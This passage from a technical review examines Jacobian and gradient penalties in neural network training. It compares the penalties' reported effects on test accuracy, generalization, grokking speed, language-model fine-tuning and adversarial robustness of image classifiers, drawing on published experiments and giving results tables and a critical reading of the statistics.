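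$$\frac1L \sum_{j=1}^{L} \sum_i \phi'(a_{j,i})^2\, \|W_{j,i}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $a_{j,i}$ is the input to the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, and $W_{j,i}$ is the corresponding row of the weight matrix. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's Jacobian. All the terms are available after the forward pass, so the penalty needs no double backpropagation. With ReLU, $\phi'$ is either 0 or 1, and the penalty becomes weight decay restricted to the units that are active for each example.

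Unlike the full Jacobian penalty, the layer-wise penalty can differ between networks that compute the same function. At an input where both units are active, the layers $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$ contribute 17 and 5, for an average of 11. The equivalent layers $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$ contribute 5 and 8, for an average of 6.5.

One advantage of this dependence is that the layer-wise penalty discourages the staircase, as ordinary weight decay would, because the steps need large weights. At $x = 1$, both hidden units in the staircase step are active and their slopes of 50 cancel, so the network's Jacobian is zero there. This cancellation doesn't reduce the layer-wise penalty, to which the first layer alone contributes $2 \times 50^2 = 5{,}000$.

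Liu and colleagues return to a global limit but learn it during training. Each layer $j$ has an adjustable bound $c_j$, the network rescales the layer's weights whenever they exceed it, and the loss includes a penalty on the product of all the bounds. The product limits sensitivity at every input, so the method avoids the failure in their cat-and-circle example without requiring a Lipschitz constant to be chosen in advance. In one of their tasks, the rescaling made training about 16% slower.

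### Comparisons on the same task

Few experiments directly compare a penalty at the data points with a spectral constraint, partly because of the computation required. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, which proposed penalizing the spectral norm of each layer, left Jacobian penalties out of its experiments on the grounds that their derivatives take too much computation.

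*Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* later compared a penalty on the spectral norm of the whole network's Jacobian with the layer-by-layer spectral penalty, the Frobenius penalty and weight decay. The tests used images of Japanese characters, images of clothing, and CIFAR-10. The whole-network penalty generalized better than earlier spectral methods while protecting well against noise. This supports the argument that bounding each layer restricts the network more than necessary. However, both spectral methods were penalties, so neither enforced a fixed Lipschitz constant.

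Martnishn's experiments include a loss-gradient penalty and spectral normalization. They cover eight datasets of images, text, tables and heart recordings, with four activation functions and five random seeds for each combination. All the networks are small and fully connected. Some of the datasets are deliberately noisy, including one set of handwritten digits with 40% of its training labels corrupted.

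| Method | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 77.39% | 74.42% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.41% | 74.61% |
| Spectral normalization | 77.11% | 75.30% |

Spectral normalization was 0.3 points worse than the loss-gradient penalty on clean data and 0.7 points better on noisy data. This would be expected if its global limit on steepness restricts the fit. Only a steep function can fit a wrong label close to correctly labelled examples, so the limit helps there but hurts where the labels are right. These differences are small, however, and Martnishn cautions that the margins between neighbouring methods are small compared with the variation across datasets.

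*Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds* (2022) tests a compromise, a Lipschitz constraint that applies only on the low-dimensional surface where the data lie. In experiments predicting the motion of a ground robot and a quadrotor, this constraint did better than both a constraint on the whole input space and manifold regularization, a penalty that encourages smoothness along the same surface.

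The two approaches may be complementary for GANs. The analysis in *Smoothness and Stability in GANs* (2020) suggests using spectral normalization and a gradient penalty together.

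## Effects on test accuracy

In Drucker and Le Cun's character-recognition tests, the loss-gradient penalty significantly improved accuracy with several architectures and test sets, especially with architectures that already did well under ordinary training. Later experiments with scarce training data also mostly showed gains. With full training sets, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 7.4 points on ImageNet, in a network trained without data augmentation, to a loss of 1.4 points on CIFAR-10.

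### Small training sets

Sokolić and colleagues compared weight decay with their penalty on the Jacobian of the probabilities. They trained fully connected networks of two to four layers on 5,000, 20,000 or 50,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They chose the strength of each regularizer on separate validation images and averaged results over five random draws of the training set and initial weights. The Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy in every case. A four-layer MNIST network trained on 20,000 images with the penalty was about as accurate as one trained on 50,000 with weight decay.

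The baselines for the convolutional networks were weight decay on MNIST, batch normalization for the first CIFAR-10 network, and standard training for the second, a wide residual network. The residual network used a penalty that needs less computation, on the gradient of one randomly chosen output with respect to each layer's input.

| Data and network | Training images | Baseline accuracy | With penalty | Share of errors removed |
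|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1,000 | 94.00% | 96.03% | 34% |
| | 5,000 | 97.59% | 98.20% | 25% |
| | 20,000 | 98.60% | 99.00% | 29% |
| | 50,000 | 99.10% | 99.35% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2,500 | 60.86% | 66.15% | 14% |
| | 10,000 | 76.35% | 80.57% | 18% |
| | 50,000 | 87.44% | 88.95% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 2,500 | 55.69% | 62.79% | 16% |
| | 10,000 | 71.79% | 78.70% | 24% |
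| | 50,000, augmented | 93.34% | 94.32% | 15% |

In these results, the penalty removes about the same share of errors regardless of the number of images. The accuracy gain in percentage points shrinks as the number of images grows, mainly because there are fewer errors left to remove. The usual summary, that the penalty helps most when data are scarce, is therefore true only of the gain in percentage points.

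Varga and colleagues trained a small LeNet with 61,706 parameters on 2,000 MNIST images. Each figure is the mean of ten runs on different random training sets, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Network | No gradient penalty | Projected logit penalty | Loss-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout or batch normalization | 96.99% (0.15) | 97.59% (0.13) | 97.56% (0.24) |
| Batch normalization | 96.89% (0.23) | 96.94% (0.27) | 96.89% (0.22) |
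| Dropout | 97.29% (0.19) | 97.65% (0.14) | 97.98% (0.12) |

Adding the loss-gradient penalty to dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, removed a quarter of the remaining errors, a share close to what Sokolić and colleagues found. Either gradient penalty alone also did better than dropout alone. What appears to be the same dropout baseline scored 97.39% and 97.40% in two other sets of ten runs, so differences of about 0.1 points between these averages mean little, but the 0.69-point gain from adding the loss-gradient penalty to dropout is well above that.

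Neither penalty helped the network with batch normalization. This seems particular to the small MNIST task, since both penalties helped a residual network with batch normalization on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over ten runs, that network's test accuracy was 55.63% with neither penalty, 57.45% with the loss-gradient penalty and 59.24% with the projected logit penalty.

The confidence penalty, which needs no second derivatives, reached 58.30% on the same task. Its standard deviation was 1.79 points and that of the projected logit penalty was 1.48, so the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. This makes the confidence penalty a serious alternative when only accuracy matters. On MNIST, combining the confidence penalty with the loss-gradient penalty reached 98.07%, compared with 97.57% for the confidence penalty alone and 97.89% for the loss-gradient penalty alone.

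Hoffman and colleagues trained on even less data, using 1, 3, 10 or 30 images per class, with 15 runs of each. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty alone raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 points over no regularization, which they do not consider statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.4 points. With 30 CIFAR-10 images per class, accuracy rose from 26.6% ± 1.0 to 30.0% ± 0.6 (95% confidence intervals). Dropout did slightly better, at 31.4%, and a combination of dropout, weight decay and the Jacobian penalty reached 33.4%.

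### Full training sets

In networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images, the Jacobian penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm on test images about thirtyfold, from 32.9 to 1.1, but did not significantly change test accuracy. Over five runs of each, accuracy was 98.9% without the penalty and 99.0% with it. Hoffman and colleagues present this as a success because their aim was robustness and the penalty did not reduce accuracy.

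On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 115.1 to 4.0 and accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. The confidence intervals (±0.4 and ±0.2 points) do not overlap, so the loss in accuracy is probably real. Dropout alone reached 80.7%, but combining it with weight decay and the Jacobian penalty gave 78.6%. Weight decay on its own improved accuracy, so the Jacobian penalty is the more likely cause of this drop.

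Varga and colleagues also trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, augmenting the images with random shifts and reflections. They did one run for each penalty weight $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Projected logit penalty | Loss-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.71% | 93.71% |
| 0.0001 | 93.74% | 93.98% |
| 0.0003 | 93.66% | 94.08% |
| 0.001 | 93.55% | 93.94% |
| 0.003 | 93.54% | 94.04% |
| 0.01 | 93.01% | 94.14% |
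| 0.03 | 92.49% | 93.80% |
| 0.1 | 93.14% | 93.46% |

The projected logit penalty gave no clear gain at any weight. The loss-gradient penalty reached 94.14% at its best weight, a gain of 0.43 points, but this is the highest of seven test-set results and so probably overstates the benefit. Accuracy averaged 94.04% across the five weights from 0.0001 to 0.01, which suggests a gain closer to 0.3 points. Even this estimate depends on a single baseline run, and if that run scored low by chance, the penalty looks better than it should at every weight.

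The effect of data augmentation is clearest on ImageNet, the largest of the image datasets. Sokolić and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on it, with images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and again used their layer-by-layer penalty, which takes less computation.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.82% | 28.29% | 61.53 |
| Penalty | 59.52% | 35.69% | 23.83 |
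| Augmentation | 59.89% | 46.75% | 13.14 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 59.54% | 47.51% | 12.03 |

Without augmentation, the penalty raised test accuracy by 7.4 points and lowered training accuracy by 30.3. The gap between the two therefore shrank by 37.7 points, which greatly overstates the benefit. Augmentation alone raised test accuracy by 18.5 points, and adding the penalty raised it by another 0.8.

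### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement over the logit penalty may come from differences in its weight. Hoffman and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$ on MNIST, based on both accuracy and robustness to noise, and used it on CIFAR-10 without further tuning. Their formula halves the penalty, so this weight is equivalent to 0.005 in the code of Varga and colleagues. That is fifty times the 0.0001 that Varga and colleagues found best on the full CIFAR-10 set. The closest values to 0.005 that they tried were 0.003 and 0.01, and both gave accuracy below the baseline. The two groups used different networks and possibly different input scales, so this comparison is rough, but it would explain the loss of accuracy that Hoffman and colleagues saw.

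It also fits the gains Varga and colleagues found with few images. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, their best weight was 0.003, close to 0.005. A weight that is about right for a small training set may be far too large for the full one.

More data should call for a weaker penalty, and the reason is easiest to see in a ReLU network without biases, where the logits equal $J(x)\,x$. Suppose $x = (1, 0)$ and one row of the Jacobian is $(3, 5)$. The corresponding logit is 3, and would still be 3 if the 5 were replaced by 0. Walker and colleagues point out that removing the 5 would therefore not reduce the ordinary loss at this example. But at the nearby input $(1, 0.2)$, with the same units active, the 5 raises the logit from 3 to 4. The penalty removes such components without affecting the fit at $x$. When many training examples are close to $x$, the ordinary loss on those examples already determines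 how the logit should vary, so the penalty is less useful and may start to remove sensitivity that the network needs.

The choice of derivative probably matters too. Penalties on the loss gradient and the probabilities shrink as the network fits its training examples, but the logit penalty does not. On full training sets, the first two improved accuracy, while the logit penalty left it unchanged or lowered it. This may be because a shrinking penalty is less likely to interfere with the fit at the end of training. But the difference may also come from tuning, since Sokolić and colleagues and Varga and colleagues both searched for good penalty weights. And on small MNIST training sets, the probability penalty did worse than the logit penalty.

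Gradient penalties also improve accuracy less when training already includes other regularizers. The ImageNet results show this for augmentation. Varga and colleagues found a similar but small effect for weight decay on MNIST, where the loss-gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.70 points without weight decay and 0.52 points with it. A comparison with an unregularized network is therefore a poor guide to how much the penalty would add to a well-tuned training procedure.

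### New people and new handwriting

The experiments so far use training and test images from the same source. Sokolić and colleagues also used LaRED, a set of depth images of 81 hand gestures made by ten people. They trained on images of six people, then tested on new images of those six and on images of the other four.

| Training images | Same people: weight decay | Same people: Jacobian penalty | New people: weight decay | New people: Jacobian penalty |
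|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 61.40% | 63.56% | 31.53% | 32.62% |
| 5,000 | 76.59% | 79.14% | 38.11% | 39.62% |
| 10,000 | 87.01% | 88.24% | 41.18% | 42.85% |
| 50,000 | 97.18% | 97.54% | 45.12% | 46.78% |

The penalty improved accuracy in every case, and for new people the gain did not shrink with more data. But the gain is small compared with the accuracy gap between new people and those in the training set. With 50,000 images and weight decay, that gap is 52 points, and the penalty recovers 1.7 of them.

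Hoffman and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and tested them on 2,007 digits from USPS, an older collection whose smaller images they enlarged to match. Over five runs, accuracy was 80.4% without regularization, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, 81.9% with dropout and 83.3% with weight decay. The intervals for the Jacobian penalty and the unregularized network overlap, so the evidence that the penalty helped on its own is weak. All three regularizers together reached 85.7%, but dropout and weight decay were not tested together without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

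The modest effects are unsurprising because a Jacobian penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in any direction, whereas a different person's hand or a different scanner changes an image by a large amount in particular directions.

### The correlation between sensitivity and generalization

Networks that are less sensitive to input changes tend to generalize better, even when they differ in many other ways. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, by Novak, Bahri and colleagues, is the largest study of this correlation. They trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks with random combinations of depth, width, activation, optimizer, learning rate and other settings. To separate generalization from the ability to fit, they compared only networks that classified the whole training set correctly, which left 2,160 for CIFAR-10. Among these, networks with a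 smaller average Jacobian norm on the test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The same correlation held on three other image datasets.

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks: An Empirical Study* (2018) compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Using true labels instead of random ones, data augmentation, ReLU instead of a saturating activation, and small batches instead of the full training set each improved generalization and reduced the Jacobian norm. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended this work to convolutional networks. It found that sensitivity to random input noise predicts test loss, even when measured before training, and that dropout and batch normalization reduce both sensitivity and test loss.

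The correlation between a smaller norm and better accuracy does not establish that reducing the norm will improve accuracy, for at least two reasons. Augmentation or a smaller batch could improve generalization by some other route and lower the norm as a side effect. Part of the correlation also comes from softmax, because Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian of the probabilities. For the correct class, the norm of the probability's input gradient is $p_y$ times that of the loss gradient, which makes it roughly proportional to $p_y(1 - p_y)$ if the logits are about equally sensitive everywhere. This factor is about 0.01 when $p_y$ is 0.99 and 0.24 when $p_y$ is 0.6. A network that is unsure about many test images will therefore have both a larger average norm and more errors, even if its logits are no more sensitive. Novak and colleagues derive this relationship, and it matched their measurements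 on individual test images. They also mention that the norm of the logit Jacobian, which has no such link to the loss, predicted test performance less well.

The images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, so the relationship is not monotonic for individual images. These small-norm errors are presumably confident mistakes, where the network assigns the correct class a probability $p_y$ close to zero.

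Hoffman and colleagues compared regularizers on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which is a more direct test because the network and data stay the same.

| Regularizer | Jacobian norm on test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 184.2 | 80.7% |
| None | 115.1 | 76.8% |
| Weight decay | 29.4 | 77.8% |
| All three combined | 5.2 | 78.6% |
| Jacobian penalty | 4.0 | 75.4% |

The network with the largest Jacobian norm was the most accurate, and the one with the smallest was the least accurate. Dropout improved accuracy but made the logits more sensitive, whereas it reduced sensitivity in the 2020 study. The table shows that a smaller Jacobian norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy. It does not refute the correlation, because it covers only five settings of one small network with an untuned penalty weight and uses the Jacobian of the logits.

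The small-data experiments show that adding a penalty can raise accuracy. Together with the full-data results, they suggest that accuracy is highest at an intermediate norm, which depends on how much the training data already constrain the function. The correlation across networks is not enough to locate this optimum, because few of those networks had norms below it.

### Ordinary training already limits the Jacobian

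Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, offer a reason why an explicit penalty might add so little. They define the *geometric complexity* of a network over a dataset $D$ as

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \|J(x)\|_F^2 .$$

On the training set, this is the Jacobian penalty without its coefficient. They find that many standard training choices keep it low without an explicit penalty.

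With standard random initialization, a deep ReLU network starts close to the zero function, which has zero geometric complexity, and deeper networks start closer to it. Training then has to increase the complexity to fit the data. When Dherin and colleagues fitted a large network to ten points on a parabola, the curve started almost flat and bent gradually, and at each stage it was about as short as possible for how well it fit the points.

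Large learning rates and small batches also keep the complexity low. The explanation goes through the gradient with respect to the weights, which earlier theory had shown that gradient descent with finite steps tends to keep small. This gradient is closely related to the input gradient. For a single output $f$, let $\delta$ be its derivative with respect to the first layer's values before the activation, $W_1x + b_1$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $W_1$ is $\delta x^\top$ and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $W_1^\top \delta$, so

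$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2 \;\le\; \|W_1\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \;=\; \frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|_F .$$

If the first layer's weights stay moderate, anything that makes the output less sensitive to those weights also limits its sensitivity to the input.

Strengthening explicit regularizers also lowered geometric complexity in the experiments, whether the regularizer was a penalty on each layer's spectral norm, a penalty on the loss's gradient with respect to the weights, or weight decay. Geometric complexity also rose and fell with the test loss during double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger.

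In one of their experiments, the complexity of a residual network on CIFAR-10 also fell as the proportion of wrong training labels increased, so low complexity is not necessarily good. When labels are unreliable, less confident predictions probably fit them better, and these require smaller logits and hence smaller derivatives. Novak and colleagues found larger norms with random labels, but their networks had memorized every label, and they measured derivatives of the probabilities on test images.

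Dherin and colleagues ask whether penalizing geometric complexity directly, without the other mechanisms, would be enough to improve performance. Hoffman and colleagues' MNIST results suggest that often it would not. Weight decay alone reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 4.6 and gave an accuracy of 99.2%. The Jacobian penalty reduced the norm further, to 1.1, with an accuracy of 99.0%. Training already makes the function fairly smooth, so smoothing it further with an explicit penalty may do little for accuracy.

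### Generalizing sooner

A penalty might also help a network reach a given accuracy sooner. In some settings a network fits its training set quickly but does well on test data only after much more training, a delay known as grokking. Walker and colleagues tested whether a Jacobian penalty shortens this delay in fully connected networks. For each task, they trained networks from ten random initializations and counted the epochs (passes through the training set) until test performance reached a fixed target.

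| Task | Ordinary training, epochs | With Jacobian penalty, epochs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 101 | 20 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 329 | 6.3 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Modular addition | 265 | 166 | 1.6 |

All five differences are statistically significant, and the penalty was more consistent than two other methods designed to speed up grokking. But every run with ordinary training also reached the target eventually, so these results concern speed, not final accuracy. Each epoch with the penalty also takes about twice as much computation. Measured by total computation, the speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.6 would disappear, while the larger ones would remain substantial.

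It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary training. Sokolić and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 120 epochs, so a setup that needs more than 2,000 is far from normal practice. Walker and colleagues also found that forcing the Jacobian to zero severely damages performance.

### Tables, text and language models

Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. Martnishn's 2026 comparison covers more kinds of data, with 960 runs. Averaged over every dataset and activation, accuracy was 76.27% with no regularizer, 76.36% with the loss-gradient penalty, 76.37% with weight decay, 76.55% with dropout and 76.70% with DREG, Martnishn's layer-by-layer penalty.

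DREG did significantly better than no regularizer, weight decay and the loss-gradient penalty across the 32 combinations of dataset and activation, but not significantly better than dropout. More than half of its total advantage across the eight datasets came from MNIST with 3,500 training images and 40% of the labels corrupted, where it beat the average of the other methods by 1.29 points.

Martnishn attributes the pattern to scarce data, but corrupted labels are at least as plausible an explanation, since the advantage was only 0.42 points on clean MNIST with 7,000 images and absent on a set of 5,600 reviews. The loss-gradient penalty gained a negligible 0.09 points over no regularizer, but Martnishn describes no search for its weight, and Varga and colleagues found this penalty the most sensitive to tuning.

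There is less evidence on transformers. *DREG* found that its penalty worked best with GELU, the usual activation in transformers, and suggests that it may be useful for them, but the study tested only fully connected networks. For pretrained language models, *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) proposes JacHess, a method for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. A model can't be differentiated with respect to text, so JacHess differentiates with respect to the vectors that represent the text. It penalizes the Jacobian and Hessian of the intermediate layers, estimating them from a random subset of each layer's outputs.

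The method is reported to improve both accuracy on new data and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Because it penalizes first and second derivatives with equal weights, these results do not isolate the effect of a Jacobian penalty.

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) compared three ways of dividing the penalty among layers: equal weights, larger weights for the layers that were smoothest before fine-tuning, and larger weights for the least smooth layers. Putting the most weight on the layers that were already smooth worked best. This suggests that smoothness is not valuable everywhere, since the least smooth layers had the most to gain. The 2024 work explains that this weighting preserves the pattern of smoothness from pretraining, and with it what the model has already learned. Part of the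 benefit may therefore come from keeping fine-tuning close to the original model.

Smoothness during pretraining may also matter. In *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024) connect the geometric complexity of a pretrained network's features to neural collapse, in which the features of all examples in a class gather around a single point. Training choices that lowered the complexity also increased collapse, including on classes absent from pretraining, and this helped the network learn new classes from a few examples. As with the correlation across image classifiers, these choices could affect transfer in other ways, so the result is more a reason to test an explicit penalty in pretraining than evidence that one would work.

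## Effects on robustness to noise and adversarial examples

For small perturbations, a loss-gradient penalty can make an image classifier almost as robust as adversarial training does. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed this on ImageNet in 2024, using a transformer with smooth activations. Earlier results are harder to interpret because the penalties were usually weaker and some of the attacks were too weak to test robustness well.

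### How researchers measure robustness

The simplest test is to add random noise to the test images and measure how accuracy falls as the noise grows. Adversarial tests search for a perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image, within a limit that is usually a maximum change per pixel. This maximum is usually 4/255 of the pixel range on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unperturbed images, and *robust accuracy* is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

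The fast gradient sign method perturbs an image in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind and moves the image back whenever a step exceeds the limit on perturbation size. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. These attacks all use the gradients of the target network. A transferred attack doesn't need the target's gradients, because it uses images perturbed to fool a different network.

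An attack can miss a harmful perturbation, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true one. AutoAttack, now the standard test, reduces this problem by running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if they all fail. It includes versions of PGD as well as a search for the nearest decision boundary and Square, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. For one CIFAR-10 defence with a discontinuous activation, it gave a robust accuracy of 18.5%, which further runs of two of its component attacks lowered to 7.4%.

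### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that occurs when misleading gradients cause an attack to fail. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) write that stronger attacks broke many early defences that relied on it, and that this led to AutoAttack.

Shrinking the gradient does not stop a sign-based attack, since multiplying the gradient by 0.001 leaves all its signs unchanged. The attack fails only if the gradient is exactly zero or points in an unhelpful direction. Rounding can make it zero. If the correct logit leads all the others by 110, the other probabilities are so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The prediction error $p - \mathbf{y}$ is then exactly zero, and so is the loss gradient $J^\top(p - \mathbf{y})$, however large the Jacobian is.

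Ross and Doshi-Velez observed this in networks trained with defensive distillation, an early defence that divides the logits by a constant (50 in their case) only during training. A gap of 3 between two logits during training therefore becomes a gap of 150 at test time. On two of their three datasets, the one-step attack usually left the images unchanged, so the networks appeared perfectly robust. But perturbations made on other networks fooled them as easily as they fooled undefended networks.

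Gradient masking also occurs in ordinary networks. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 with ten steps of PGD, the network still classified 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet images correctly. The L1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on those images and about 3,000 on the rest. Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified every image.

Researchers may suspect gradient penalties of masking gradients because they train the network to shrink the quantity that most attacks follow, and a network can lower its loss-gradient penalty just by scaling up its logits, which doesn't move the decision boundary. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that researchers had learned to distrust any defence based on small gradients. Without masking, an attack on the network itself should do more damage than one transferred from another network, extra steps should not weaken the attack, and accuracy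 should fall to zero as the allowed perturbation grows.

### Attacks transferred from other networks

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They compared it with no defence, defensive distillation and adversarial training. Adversarial training used one-step perturbations of size 0.3 and averaged the loss on perturbed and unperturbed images. They attacked every network with adversarial examples generated against each of the four networks.

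On all three datasets, the network trained with the gradient penalty was the most resistant to large adversarial perturbations generated using other networks. The adversarially trained network sometimes did slightly better against perturbations of size up to 0.3, the size used in its training. But the penalized network seemed vulnerable to attacks that used its own gradients, and the resulting examples fooled all the other networks equally well.

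The transfer results probably overstate robustness, since Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the penalty weight by accuracy on transferred one-step examples. Transfer attacks are also a limited test, because a perturbation that exploits an undefended network's most sensitive directions may not exploit those of a network trained differently. A real attacker might have access to the defended network or a good imitation of it.

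Direct attacks, which use the model's own gradients, did more damage than transferred ones, and this counts against gradient masking. If the penalty had merely hidden the gradients, direct attacks would have done less damage than transferred ones, as happened with distillation.

Combining the gradient penalty with adversarial training gave the best results on SVHN, both under direct attack and against adversarial examples made on ordinary networks. The two defences failed on different images, which suggests that their effects differ. The combined defence still did not withstand adversarial examples made on a network trained with the gradient penalty.

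### Noise and many-step attacks

Hoffman and colleagues found that, on MNIST, penalizing the Jacobian of the logits protected against random noise better than weight decay or dropout. The penalty also beat an adversarial training baseline under the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, and combining it with adversarial training worked better still.

That baseline was weak, though. It was trained on perturbations from the one-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, while the PGD attack in the test could change each pixel by up to 32/255. The comparison shows that the penalty helps, but not that it can replace adversarial training with perturbations as large as those in the test.

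The CIFAR-10 results were mixed. The penalty still helped against noise and the Carlini-Wagner attack, in both a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. Adding it to adversarial training did not consistently help against PGD attacks strong enough to cause many errors. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this may be an artifact of PGD, whose simple search overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The penalty makes the loss smoother and therefore easier to search, so PGD may overestimate this distance less in the penalized networks than in the others.

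This is plausible, because in tests by Hoffman and colleagues the Carlini-Wagner attack found shorter perturbations than PGD and did not show the same reversal. But they had not tuned the attack carefully, and for some images it found no perturbation of any size that fooled ResNet-18.

They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet once for each of four penalty weights, from 0 to 0.001. The penalty improved robustness to both attacks but had no visible effect on robustness to noise. They suggest that the network was already robust to noise.

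The size of the images supports this explanation, because an attack's advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixels. If the components of the loss gradient have similar sizes, an attack on an MNIST image has 28 times the effect of random noise of the same size per pixel, and an attack on a 224 by 224 colour image has 388 times the effect. An ImageNet classifier can therefore be very vulnerable to attacks that change each pixel no more than noise it can easily tolerate, which leaves a penalty much more room to improve performance under attack than under noise.

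### ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman compared their finite-difference penalty with seven-step adversarial training. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with PGD, Carlini-Wagner, an attack that needs no gradients, and one that searches along the decision boundary. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation. The accuracies in the table are converted from their error rates. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracies, which count a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five that score highest.

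| Dataset and training | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% |
| CIFAR-10, squared L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% |
| CIFAR-10, squared L1 penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% |
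| ImageNet (top-5), plain | 93.06% | 9.79% | 1.06% |
| ImageNet (top-5), squared L2 penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 92.34% | 29.44% | 2.47% |
| ImageNet (top-5), squared L2 penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 89.74% | 47.21% | 4.07% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the stronger penalty was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the best adversarially trained network under attacks of size 2/255, and 12.7 points less accurate at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman describe the difference as about 5 points, which matches only the gap under 8/255 attacks between the penalized network and the one adversarially trained at 2/255. The latter is arguably the more relevant comparison, since it was also more accurate than the penalized network on clean images.

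On ImageNet, the penalty raised top-5 accuracy from about 10% to 47% under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2/255, but accuracy was close to zero at 8/255. The paper doesn't compare this network with an adversarially trained one, because training one on ImageNet would have taken too long. The ImageNet penalty also used the L2 norm, which is better suited to defending against attacks limited by Euclidean distance than attacks limited per pixel. The average Euclidean distance needed to fool the network rose from 0.55 to 1.75.

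The evidence against gradient masking comes mostly from testing with a variety of attacks. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, as expected if the gradients are informative, although other attacks found closer ones for a significant minority. Finlay and Oberman also estimated theoretical upper limits on the error under attack, but these were not reliable. For the stronger CIFAR-10 penalty at 8/255, the attacks produced an error of 58.7%, above the estimated maximum of 55.3%.

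### A transformer close to adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on a much larger network. They started from a pretrained base-size Swin Transformer and trained it for 100 epochs on ImageNet with the objective

$$0.8\,\mathcal{L} + 1.2\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{4}{255},$$

where the gradient is with respect to pixel values between 0 and 1. The L1 norm is the one that matches a limit per pixel. Dividing the objective by 0.8 gives $\mathcal{L} + 1.5\,\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_1$, which to first order is the worst loss under perturbations of up to 6/255. The penalty was therefore somewhat stronger than the 4/255 test would suggest.

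Adversarial training with three PGD steps used the same data augmentation, optimizer and starting weights, following the best published recipe at the time.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| L1 loss-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

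A network trained with the penalty, and without any adversarially perturbed images, reached 92% of the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network at a perturbation size of 4/255. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher, and each training batch took about 63% as long.

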